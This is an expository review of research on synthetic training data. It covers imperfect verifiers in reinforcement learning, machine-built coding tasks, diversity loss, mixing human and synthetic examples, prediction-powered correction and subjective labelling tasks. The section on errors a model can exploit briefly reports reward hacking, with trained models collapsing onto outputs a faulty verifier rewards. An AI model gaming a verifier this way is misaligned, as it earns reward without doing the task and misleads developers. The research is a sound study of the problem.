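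A verifier that works well on easy problems can therefore pass more wrong solutions than right ones on hard problems. Rejecting right solutions does less damage than passing wrong ones. In the first example, if the verifier passed only 85 per cent of right solutions, 88 per cent of what it kept would still be right. Changing only the pass rate for wrong solutions, from 5 to 15 per cent, would lower that share to 73 per cent.

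*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. On a standard set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based program rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers but passed no wrong ones. Such programs mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. A language model used as a verifier on the same set rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and passed 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. If 30 per cent of the original answers were correct, all the answers passed by the program would be correct, compared with only 52 per cent of those passed by the language model.

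### A right answer can hide wrong reasoning

If two boxes hold two pens each, a solution that adds the number of boxes to the number of pens per box gets the right answer, 4. For three boxes of two pens, the same method gives 5 instead of 6. A verifier that checks only the final number accepts the first solution, and training on that solution teaches the model to add where it should multiply.

*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024), an early study, measured the effect of such steps on models with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems and solutions in the style of two collections, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The researchers assumed that the answers were correct, so their answer key was itself synthetic. The error rate fell slowly as the training data grew.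 Their fitted curves imply that doubling the data cut it by about 10 per cent on GSM8K and 3 per cent on MATH.

The trained model then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept up to four different ones with the right final answer. Training on these helped about as much as doubling the number of synthetic problems. The model's own solutions were easier to learn because they resembled text it was already likely to write. But when the researchers kept adding solutions to the same problems, the gains stopped, and accuracy on GSM8K eventually fell. To test whether spurious steps were to blame, they inserted steps that usually lead to a wrong answer into solutions that still reached the right one. A model trained on these solutions did worse than the model that had generated them.

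Wrong solutions made it possible to locate the bad steps. The researchers had the model complete a partial solution several times and estimated $Q_i$, the chance of reaching the right answer after step $i$. The value of a step, called its advantage, is the change in that chance:

$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}.$$

If the chance of success falls from 80 per cent before a step to 10 per cent after it, the advantage is −0.7, and the solution probably went wrong at that step. In most experiments, the researchers took eight wrong solutions to each problem, cut each one off after the step with the lowest chance of success, and trained the model to prefer a correct solution over the fragment.

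This worked about as well as training on correct solutions alone with eight times as much synthetic data. Pairing whole correct solutions with whole incorrect ones did not help, because it also discourages the good steps in an incorrect solution. The method saves data, but completing so many partial solutions takes a lot of extra computation.

### When an imperfect verifier is enough

Feng and colleagues worked out how good a verifier has to be in a simple case. Inputs come from two equally common classes, and a generator gives a share $e$ of them the wrong label. A verifier then selects which examples to keep. With unlimited data, a model trained on the selected examples matches the best possible classifier if

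$$e < \frac{1}{1 + f/t}.$$

Above this threshold, the model learns the opposite of the right labels. The error rate is below the threshold when $(1-e)t > ef$, which means that more than half of the kept labels are right. A verifier that passes 95 per cent of right labels and 5 per cent of wrong ones has a threshold of 95 per cent. It can therefore filter labels well enough for training if the generator is wrong 70 per cent of the time, but not if it is wrong 97 per cent of the time.

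The proof assumes a linear classifier and inputs from a suitable distribution, such as two overlapping bell-shaped clouds. It also assumes that the verifier judges each example independently and, in this simple version, is equally accurate for both classes. As in the proofs about accumulating data, only the labels are synthetic, so rare inputs cannot disappear.

The threshold is sharp partly because there are only two labels, so all wrong answers to a question are the same, whereas wrong answers to a mathematics problem usually differ. In the eigenvalue task, Feng and colleagues used a verifier that kept every good prediction and a chosen share of the bad ones. Without filtering, a model trained on 10 million predictions did worse than the generator, which they call collapse. The new model overtook the generator once the verifier kept no more than about 54 per cent of the bad predictions.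 Only a fifth of the generator's predictions were good, so at that point about a third of the kept ones were good. A perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy.

A stronger model is not necessarily a better verifier. In a second experiment, the researchers had Llama 2 summarise news articles, then trained it on a selection of those summaries. A fine-tuned Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2 did, but its selections were about as useful as random ones. Developers therefore need to measure $t$ and $f$ on the generator's own output.

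### Improvement from mostly poor answers

Filtering alone does not help with problems on which every attempt fails. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) proposes sending those problems to an outside labeller, such as a person, who can be wrong most of the time. The approach adapts boosting, which combines many weak classifiers by concentrating each new one on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, to a strong model with weak data.

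In each round, the model writes $k$ solutions to every problem and a verifier picks out the right ones. The labeller answers the problems that are still unsolved. The developer adds the verified solutions and all the labeller's answers, right or wrong, to the training set and trains the model again. Suppose the labeller is right 10 per cent of the time. Then a tenth of the unsolved problems gain a right answer, which the new model sometimes reproduces. When it does, the verifier accepts the answer and adds it to the verified solutions, which accumulate and come to outweigh the labeller's mistakes. The number of unsolved problems shrinks by about a tenth each round, so about 12 per cent are left after 20 rounds.

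If $\beta$ is the share of the labeller's answers that are right, $\alpha$ their total weight in each round and $\varepsilon$ the error the developer will accept, the proof requires

$$T \ge \frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{\beta} + \frac{2\alpha}{\beta\varepsilon} + 1$$

rounds. With $\beta$ at 10 per cent and both $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, that is 58 rounds. For 7,000 problems, the proof also requires about 170 solutions to each problem in every round.

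The assumptions are demanding. The model must reproduce exactly the mixture of answers in its training data, and the verifier must make no mistakes. The labeller must also solve at least a share $\beta$ of any set of problems, including the hardest ones left at the end. People who can solve the easiest tenth of a set may solve none of the rest, but Amin and colleagues suggest that they could instead correct a model's near misses. The guarantee covers only the problems in the training set.

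They tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with GSM8K and with MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks. The table gives accuracy on new problems, measured after five rounds for the methods that use the model's own solutions.

| Training data | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None after pre-training | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| Human-written solutions | 36.9% | 25.8% |
| The model's own solutions, unfiltered | 15.3% | 19.4% |
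| Its own solutions, filtered | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Filtered, plus outside answers to failed problems | 44.6% | 32.8% |
| Filtered, plus outside answers to random problems | 42.0% | 33.4% |

Filtered solutions did as well as human ones on GSM8K and better on MBPP, so machine-written solutions could replace human-written ones as long as the human answers and tests remained. The evidence for boosting is weaker. The "outside labeller" was another copy of Gemma with a budget of extra attempts, and in these runs the researchers passed on its correct solutions whenever it had any. Its useful information therefore came from the answer key, and some of the gain may be due to the extra attempts. Concentrating on failed problems added only 2.6 points on GSM8K and nothing on MBPP.

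### Errors that a model can exploit

Developers now often run the loop as reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of solutions, the verifier scores each one 1 or 0, and training makes the solutions that score above the group's average more likely. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes the verifier by a single number, $J = t - f$. Its theory predicts that random verifier errors slow learning but don't stop it as long as $J$ is above zero. Experiments with random errors in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) broadly agree. The best score on unit tests was 0.892 when the verifier misjudged 5 per cent of both right and wrong programs, and 0.869 when it misjudged 30 per cent of both, though each figure comes from a single run.

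Repeated filtering helps explain this tolerance. A verifier that passes 95 per cent of correct solutions and 50 per cent of wrong ones multiplies the odds of a correct solution by 1.9. If each new model reproduces the mixture it trained on, three rounds of filtering raise the share of correct solutions from 30 per cent to 45, 61 and then 75 per cent. But this works only if the verifier makes new mistakes each time. The faulty sorting program passes the same weak tests in every round, so repeated filtering never removes it.

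Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error a verifier makes matters more than its error rate. In an arithmetic experiment they describe, the verifier wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a correct verifier. In another, a language model used as a verifier tended to approve stock opening phrases, and eventually 94 per cent of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

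Ordinary gaps in tests can be much less harmful. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP tasks with either the original tests (about three per task) or machine-generated ones (about 105 per task). The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the model trained with them was only 0.20 points worse on new tasks, and Zhang estimated that the loss was probably no more than 0.75 points. About half of the programs that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones were wrong. Many of the rest failed because the stronger tests were faulty.

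The share of wrong programs among those rewarded did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of error, so the model had not learned to look for the gaps that let wrong programs earn rewards. The experiment lasted only 400 steps and, like its two replications, used a small model, so it does not show that larger models would also not learn to do this.

### Programming tasks built by machine

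Much larger training sets now use tasks from real software projects. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built 807,693 such tasks from pull requests, which are code changes that programmers propose on GitHub. For each task, an AI agent installed the software and wrote a script to test the repair. The researchers accepted a script only if it failed on the original code and passed on the changed code. Some scripts met this condition by searching the file for the new text instead of running the program, so a second check rejected them.

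People supplied the original code, the repair and usually a description of the bug, but machines can also make the bugs. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team kept a machine-made bug only if it made an existing test fail and removing it made the test pass again, which yielded about 800,000 tasks. Training on programming tasks may also improve performance in other subjects. *daVinci-Env* (2026), which describes 45,320 openly published programming environments, reports gains of up to 12 points on mathematics tests and 5 on science tests.

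A test that fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code can still reject a different repair that is just as good. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examines 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a widely used training set. Two AI models wrote repairs that followed the task description but differed from the original programmer's, and ran the tests on them. In 1,091 tasks, or 48 per cent, the tests rejected a repair that the models judged reasonable. Both models agreed on 963 of these tasks, but no person judged the repairs.

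Tasks that developers use to measure progress have similar faults. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing that test with SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had found that at least 59.4 per cent of 138 hard tasks in the older test rejected correct solutions, and its audit of the replacement estimated about 30 per cent of tasks were broken, according to *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026). *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) then repaired or removed 480 of the replacement's 731 public tasks. Having a language model write the tests is not a reliable remedy. *Auditing Reward Hackability* cites a finding that only 9.21 per cent of model-written test suites both accepted correct repairs and rejected incorrect ones.

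### Loss of variety

Tests that reject unusual repairs push a model towards the original programmer's approach. Reinforcement learning can narrow the range of a model's solutions even when the verifier makes no mistakes. Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct method 40 per cent of the time and by another 1 per cent of the time. The second method appears in only about 8 per cent of groups of eight attempts, so training rarely reinforces it. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a cycle in which common correct solutions get more reinforcement and so become more common.

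*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) counts how many different correct solutions, beyond the first, a model finds in eight attempts. After training, this number fell by 98 to 99 per cent in a model with half a billion parameters and by 42 to 72 per cent in larger ones. The loss could occur even when the model solved more problems, so the success rate alone would not reveal it. However, *Understanding Diversity Collapse* reports experiments in which the range of problems a model could solve grew after training.

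Models can add variety by writing new problems. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), one model writes an easier version of a theorem that another model has failed to prove. The second model then tries to prove the easier version, and the proof-checking language Lean checks each attempt. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the problem its author intended. A misstated theorem can still be useful practice for the model if it is not trivial.

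*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that systems of this kind work remarkably well where a program can check the answers. But *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that, without outside correction, a model tends to write familiar problems and neglect rare, demanding ones. Instead of using known answers, some developers treat the model's most common answer as correct. Gupta and Joshi describe one such run in which the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent over about 260 steps while the rewards kept rising. Requiring a Lean proof of the most common answer gave an average score of 35.40 on nine tests, compared with 35.56 with known answers.

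### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

No such program can judge whether a research question is interesting or an essay is persuasive. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises similar findings from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

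In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) responds to the general argument, without naming Kapoor and colleagues, that it confuses being worse at something with improving slowly. Todd estimates that models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify. On a set of more than a thousand philosophical and conceptual arguments, the match between models' and experts' scores has improved steadily and will reach human level in the first half of 2028 if the trend continues. On a set of realistic legal tasks, the best OpenAI model completed none in March 2026 and about 16 per cent in November. Todd also thinks verifiability is a matter of degree, and expects skills learned on checkable tasks to carry over to others.

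These results weaken the claim that progress is confined to mathematics and code. The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks could still be widening, because performance on open-ended tasks can improve quickly while performance on verifiable ones improves faster. The rejected papers and unusable evaluations show only that performance was low at one time. Establishing a widening gap would take repeated measurements of both kinds of task on a common scale. For training data, the harder question is who supplies the check. Todd's philosophical example has a measurable score because experts had already rated the arguments, and their ratings served as the answer key.

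## Replacing human examples in fact checking and question answering

Careful readers usually agree on whether a document supports a claim, but no proof checker or test suite can verify their judgment. Developers who train models to make this judgment have therefore paid people to write and label examples. A language model can now generate both the claims and the labels from the same documents, which raises the question of how many human examples it can replace.

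### Replacing all but a few

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) tested replacing human examples with synthetic ones on eight datasets. Four were for fact verification, in which a model decides whether a passage supports a claim, and four were for answering questions about a passage. The passages included Wikipedia sentences, scientific abstracts, business emails and children's stories.

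For each human example, Ashok and May gave GPT-3.5 that example's passage and three randomly chosen human examples, and asked it to write a new claim with a label or a new question with an answer. Without further instruction, about 90 per cent of the claims it wrote were true, compared with 33 to 60 per cent in the human datasets, so they specified the label in advance. The fully synthetic training sets therefore still relied on human examples and the human balance of labels. Ashok and May acknowledge that this setting favours synthetic data.

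They then kept the size of the training set fixed, replaced a growing share of the human examples with synthetic ones, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each mixture. All the test examples came from the original datasets. For question answering, the main measure was BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how much the wording of the model's answer overlaps with that of the reference answer.

| Dataset | All human | 90% synthetic | All synthetic |
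|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 47.9 | 44.5 | 18.2 |
| FairyTaleQA | 39.3 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
| QAConv | 35.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| ROPES | 67.0 | 71.0 | 62.1 |

Replacing the first 90 per cent of the human examples with synthetic ones lowered question-answering scores by at most 3.4 points, and the score on ROPES rose. Replacing the last 10 per cent lowered scores by between 4.6 and 26.3 points. Most of the fact-verification datasets showed the same pattern.

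A second experiment focused on the last few per cent of human examples, with 5,000 training examples for every dataset except one small one. Including 125 human examples, or 2.5 per cent, improved results on all the datasets. On the four question-answering datasets, the average gain over three runs ranged from 2 points on QAConv to 19 on CoQA. The CoQA figure is the least reliable. Models trained on that dataset with 250 human examples did worse on average than those trained with 125, which suggests training was unstable.

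The drop in performance as the last human examples were replaced also appeared when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the synthetic examples, and when the researchers fine-tuned other models. With only 1,000 training examples, the results were noisier and a few runs showed no drop. In Arabic, Georgian and Indonesian, the steep decline began at different shares of synthetic data, so it does not always start at 90 per cent.

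### What 125 examples could teach

Ashok and May looked for differences between human and synthetic examples. In all four question-answering datasets, the synthetic questions and answers tended to be longer. Synthetic examples also copied more wording from the passage, whereas people more often rephrased it. People mostly asked about the beginning of a passage, while GPT-3.5's questions were drawn from all parts of it. A lack of variety doesn't seem to be the problem, since 20 per cent of the human claims in FEVER, a fact-verification dataset, were duplicates, compared with 5.5 per cent of the synthetic ones.

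The researchers also compared the mistakes of models trained on all-human and all-synthetic data but found no clear pattern, so the cause of the final drop remains uncertain. For question answering, answer length is a plausible explanation. If the reference answer is "group F" and the model writes "Group F made its fire from smaller pieces of wood", the answer is correct but gets a low BLEU score. A hundred or so examples could teach a model how short the answers should be and that they are usually near the start of the passage, but are unlikely to teach it to read better.

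Copying may matter more for fact verification, where synthetic and human claims were of similar length. If true synthetic claims mostly repeat the passage's wording, a model can learn to match words and then fail when a person paraphrases. It is less clear whether 125 examples would correct this.

Another test supports the idea that the few human examples mainly teach the conventions of a particular dataset. Ashok and May trained models on two fact-verification datasets and tested them on a third. Moving from all-human to all-synthetic data lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 7.4 percentage points, but accuracy did not drop suddenly when the last human examples were replaced. Replacing the first quarter of the human examples lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 2.4 points, and replacing the last quarter lowered it by 0.5 to 2.9.

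Human examples therefore seem to have brought a general benefit, roughly in proportion to their number, and an extra benefit when a few came from the same source as the test data. The extra benefit carries over to developers whose users write like the people who made the dataset. For other developers, it partly reflects those people's habits, and they would do better to collect the 125 examples from their intended users.

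### The price at which people are cheaper

To compare costs, Ashok and May trained models on synthetic datasets of different sizes $x$ and fitted the curve

$$y = a_0 + a_1 \ln x$$

to their scores $y$. They then added 200 human examples to a synthetic dataset, measured the new score $y^*$, and used the curve to find the size of a purely synthetic dataset that would match it:

$$x^* = \exp\left(\frac{y^* - a_0}{a_1}\right).$$

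On WANLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, matching the 200 human examples took more than 17,000 additional synthetic ones. If $c_h$ is the price of a human example and $c_s$ the price of a synthetic one, the two options cost the same when

$$200\,c_h = 17{,}000\,c_s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{c_h}{c_s} = 85.$$

Getting the improvement from human examples is cheaper if each costs less than 85 times as much as a synthetic one. Ashok and May give the ratio as 73, which would correspond to 14,600 synthetic examples. They also seem to swap the two prices when they write that human annotation is worthwhile if a synthetic example costs more than 73 times as much as a human one.

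The ratio varies enormously between datasets. The table uses the median of the researchers' estimates for each one.

| Dataset | Synthetic examples needed to match 200 human ones | Break-even price ratio |
|---|---|---|
| FairyTaleQA | 36,901 | 185 |
| WANLI | 16,905 | 85 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | 30 |
| FEVER | 237 | 1.2 |

These estimates are fragile because a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in the number of examples. Suppose each doubling of a synthetic dataset of 3,000 examples adds one point. A gain of three points is then worth 21,000 extra examples, and four points is worth 45,000. For WANLI, the middle half of the estimates ran from 9,711 to 22,931, which gives ratios of 49 to 115.

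The "human" examples in WANLI were also partly synthetic, because GPT-3 drafted them and people then revised and labelled the drafts. The ratio for WANLI therefore measures the value of human editing and judgement more than the value of human writing.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human example costs $1.30 and a synthetic one $0.0102 or $0.0194, depending on the task, which makes the human example about 127 or 67 times as expensive. These prices are for preference data, in which each example has two answers and a judgement of which is better, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of fact-checking examples. At these prices, 200 human examples would cost $260, and 17,000 synthetic ones would cost $173 or $330.

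Almost all of the synthetic cost, however, came from having a second model judge each pair 32 times. For the cheaper task, generating the text cost $15.56 for about 105,000 examples. Ashok and May's method does not use repeated judging. At the same generation price, 17,000 examples would cost about $2.50. If they were as good as GPT-3.5's, synthetic data would be much cheaper than human data for all four datasets.

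The stronger argument for human examples is that more synthetic data may never produce the same improvement. The fitted curve assumes that each doubling of synthetic data helps as much as the last. Ashok and May suspect that this assumption is wrong for FairyTaleQA, where human data may allow performance that no amount of synthetic data can match.

### Results with newer generators

Later studies give some support to the idea of a plateau. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) reports that, for text classification in several languages, synthetic and human examples worked about equally well up to about 100 examples. Beyond that, human examples continued to help, while the benefit of synthetic ones began to level off. At 400 examples, the gap was up to 5 per cent for widely used languages and up to 10 per cent for those with less available text. The tasks included sarcasm detection,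 on which people often disagree, so the gap may be smaller for fact checking.

*What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) describes a similar limit in question answering. Adding generated data helped at first, but a model with 1 billion parameters got worse when the generated share was high, such as 80 per cent.

*Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite result. On every dataset tested, small models learned much more from synthetic questions and answers than from an equal number of the original examples. A teacher model wrote the synthetic data, which could therefore include knowledge that the original examples lacked. On one number puzzle, pairing the teacher's answers with the original questions worked slightly better than also using the teacher's questions, because some of those questions were poor.

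Wrong labels are probably not the main weakness of newer synthetic data for fact checking. In *SynClaimEval* (2025), a study of claims about long documents, three people checked synthetic claims against their sources and agreed with 97 to 99 per cent of the labels. But a correctly labelled claim can still be a poor training example, since a claim copied almost word for word from its source is easy to label and teaches a model little.

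None of these studies repeats Ashok and May's experiment with a newer generator, so they don't show whether the threshold has moved. They suggest that the threshold depends on the task and on how much information the generator adds to the human examples. A developer can find the threshold for a particular task by training models on mixtures with 0, 2.5, 5 and 10 per cent human data and testing each model on fresh human examples.

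### Correcting an average with a human sample

A small set of human examples can do more for estimating a quantity than for training a model. Suppose a newspaper wants to know what share of 100,000 claims in its archive are supported by their cited sources. A language model can label them all, but its errors may bias the estimate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to correct for this.

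The newspaper has people check a random sample of $n$ claims, which the model labels too. Let $Y_i$ be the human label of claim $i$ in this sample, with 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported, and let $f(X_i)$ be the model's label. The model also labels the $N$ remaining claims, $\tilde X_j$. The estimate is the average machine label plus the average difference between the human and machine labels:

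$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i - f(X_i)\bigr).$$

Suppose the model labels 70 per cent of the unchecked claims as supported. People check 400 other claims and find that 252 are supported (63 per cent), while the model labels 288 of them as supported (72 per cent). The model overestimates support by 9 percentage points on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 9 = 61 per cent.

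The margin of error depends mainly on how often the two kinds of label disagree. Suppose the model wrongly accepted 44 of the 400 claims and wrongly rejected 8. The variance of the difference between the two labels is then 52/400 − 0.09², or about 0.122, compared with 0.63 × 0.37, or about 0.233, for the human labels alone. The 95 per cent margins are as follows.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
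|---|---|---|
| Machine labels only | 70% | ±0.3 points |
| Human labels only | 63% | ±4.7 points |
| Machine labels with human correction | 61% | ±3.4 points |

The first row is the most misleading, because its margin accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for the model's bias. Using only human labels, the newspaper would need about 760 of them to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

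Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator", as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge. The human-checked examples must be a random sample of the same population. If the newspaper's staff checked only short, easy claims, they would measure the model's errors on those claims and apply the wrong correction. As with any test set, the sample must not have been used to train the model.

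The method corrects the average without correcting the individual labels. The newspaper would know that the model accepts too many claims, but not which of the 100,000 it got wrong. A fact checker trained on those labels would still learn the same mistakes. Kulynych and colleagues likewise treat training a model and reducing the variance of an estimate as separate uses of synthetic data, with different conditions for success.

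### When the correction makes the estimate worse

With a very large number of machine labels, the correction reduces error only if the human label minus the machine label varies less from claim to claim than the human label alone. Even a highly accurate labeller can fail this condition. Suppose only 2 per cent of claims are fabricated, and the model correctly classifies 95 per cent of both fabricated and genuine claims. It will wrongly flag 4.9 per cent of all claims as fabricated, more than twice the share that are. The number of these false alarms in the human-labelled sample varies by chance, which adds more noise than the machine labels remove. With 400 human labels, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points using human labels alone and 2.1 points with the correction.

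A refinement is to give the machine labels a weight, $\lambda$. If $\bar Y_n$ is the average human label, and $\bar f_n$ and $\bar f_N$ are the average machine labels on the checked and unchecked claims, then

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n).$$

A weight of 0 ignores the machine labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, even if the machine labels are biased. For the fabricated claims, the best weight is about 0.28, which reduces the margin to 1.2 points.

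*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for how much machine labels reduce the need for human ones. With the best weight and plenty of machine labels, the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of roughly $R^2$, the square of the correlation between human and machine labels. In the first example, $R^2$ is 0.52, so the newspaper needs about half as many human labels. For the fabricated claims, $R^2$ is 0.25, so it needs only about a quarter fewer, even though the model is 95 per cent accurate.

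In practice, the newspaper has to estimate the best weight from its human sample, and a small sample may give a poor one. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculate the cost of this. If the labels follow a bell curve, the weighted method beats human labels alone only when the correlation, positive or negative, is larger in size than

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}.$$

The correlation has to exceed 0.2 with 27 human labels and 0.1 with 102. This requirement is modest, but a model whose labels are unrelated to the truth always makes the estimate slightly worse.

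Mani and colleagues also found that the usual formula can make the margin of error too narrow when the same sample is used to choose the weight and make the estimate. In a test on protein data with a correlation of 0.81, intervals from 20 labels contained the true value only 87 per cent of the time. It is safer to choose the weight on one half of the sample, make the estimate with the other half, then swap the halves and average the results.

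### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers and companies have used language models to replace survey respondents without any such correction. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate each persona's feelings towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Study, a large survey of real people. But Ashok and May cite the study as evidence that such replacement is unreliable.

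A simulation can get the average right and still be seriously wrong. If half the public rates a group at 20 out of 100 and the other half at 80, a simulation in which everyone answers 50 has the right average but shows none of the division.

Averages can also be wrong. In 2025 the polling company Verasight tested a popular method in which a model predicts a real person's answers from their demographic and political traits. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes the results. The models missed the real figures on approval of President Trump and voting intentions for Congress by 4 to 23 percentage points. The error averaged about 8 points for the main demographic groups and reached 30 for Pacific Islanders. About 3 per cent of people answered "don't know", but even the best model almost never did.

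Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff), a later test with 2,000 American adults, found that simulated respondents failed on non-political questions too. Academic researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 language models with a large American election survey. Performance varied widely between models and changed with the wording of the prompt. The models were also weak on subgroups, although supporters often call these a strength of simulated respondents.

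*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) applies the prediction-powered correction to such surveys. The pollster interviews a random sample of real people, has the model simulate the same people, and uses the differences to correct a larger simulated sample. If the real and simulated answers have a correlation of 0.5, the rule of thumb implies that the pollster would need a quarter fewer interviews, or 750 instead of 1,000.

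The correction helps least with the small groups that pollsters find hardest to reach. If only 30 members of a group take part, the margin of error on an evenly divided yes-or-no question is about 18 points. With the same correlation of 0.5, a well-chosen weight would reduce it only to about 15.

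## Synthetic data for humour, sarcasm and hate speech

Researchers call a labelling task subjective when careful people disagree about the right label, as they often do about whether a joke is funny or a post is hateful. Synthetic data for these tasks is harder to produce, because the generator's examples have to match what a particular group of people would call humour or hate. The data is also harder to test, because the labels in the test set are those people's opinions.

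### Ten tasks ranked by subjectivity

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, ran the first systematic test of whether subjectivity limits the usefulness of synthetic data. They gave 54 crowd workers ten pairs of classification tasks each and asked which task in each pair was more objective. A task counted as objective if clear features of the text, such as keywords, determined the label without personal interpretation. The researchers used the 540 answers to rank ten tasks, and classifying news by topic ranked as the most objective.

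GPT-3.5 then wrote 3,000 examples for every label, in two versions. In the first, the prompts contained no real examples, while in the second, each prompt included a few drawn from a tenth of the real training data. The researchers fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models, on the synthetic examples alone or on an equal number of real ones, and tested them on real texts.

They scored the models by macro-F1. For a single class, F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the model's positive predictions that are right, with recall $R$, the share of true cases it finds:

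$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The table lists BERT's scores, ordered roughly from the most objective task to the most subjective.

| Task | Real data | Synthetic, no real examples in the prompt | Synthetic, real examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Relations between named things | 98.6 | 92.4 | 96.4 |
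| Film reviews | 87.6 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Spam text messages | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Emotion in Reddit comments | 93.7 | 72.7 | 81.9 |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Emotion in tweets | 77.7 | 58.1 | 64.6 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
| Financial news | 83.2 | 48.2 | 70.6 |
| Humour | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 |

When the prompt contained no real examples, training on synthetic data instead of real data lowered BERT's score by 6 points on news topics and 41 on humour. The average loss was 5.5 points on the four most objective tasks and 27.4 on the other six. Adding real examples to the prompt reduced the losses to 3.8 points on news and 10.1 on humour, and the two averages to about 4 and 11. RoBERTa's results were similar. The pattern was also the same on the six tasks where GPT-2 and Llama 2 were tried as generators.

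Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 could not cover the full range of ways people joke or express emotion. They measured how far each text was from its nearest neighbour in the same dataset. Synthetic texts were generally closer together than real ones, and the difference was larger on the subjective tasks.

### What the test labels measured

The researchers also had crowd workers label a sample of the test texts. They summarised the agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ that chance alone would produce:

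$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Alpha is 1 for full agreement and about 0 for random labelling. It was 0.51 for news topics but 0.06 for humour, 0.01 for sarcasm and −0.03 for financial news. A simpler measure, the share of workers who chose the most common label, was 0.64 for sarcasm, with about eight workers per headline. Eight people choosing between two labels by tossing coins would also average 0.64.

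If readers cannot agree on which headlines are sarcastic, a model trained on real headlines should not be able to score 90. It could do so because every sarcastic headline in the dataset came from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, and every other headline from *HuffPost*. The model could learn to tell the two publications apart, whereas GPT-3.5, given no examples, wrote sarcasm in general. Some of the 39-point loss therefore reflects the two publications' writing habits. Something similar may have happened with humour, where a score of 97 is also far above what the agreement between readers would suggest.

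The other four subjective tasks still lost 21 points on average, so the overall finding holds without these two. But subjectivity is not the only plausible cause. Li and colleagues note that financial news requires specialist vocabulary, and that formality may matter too.

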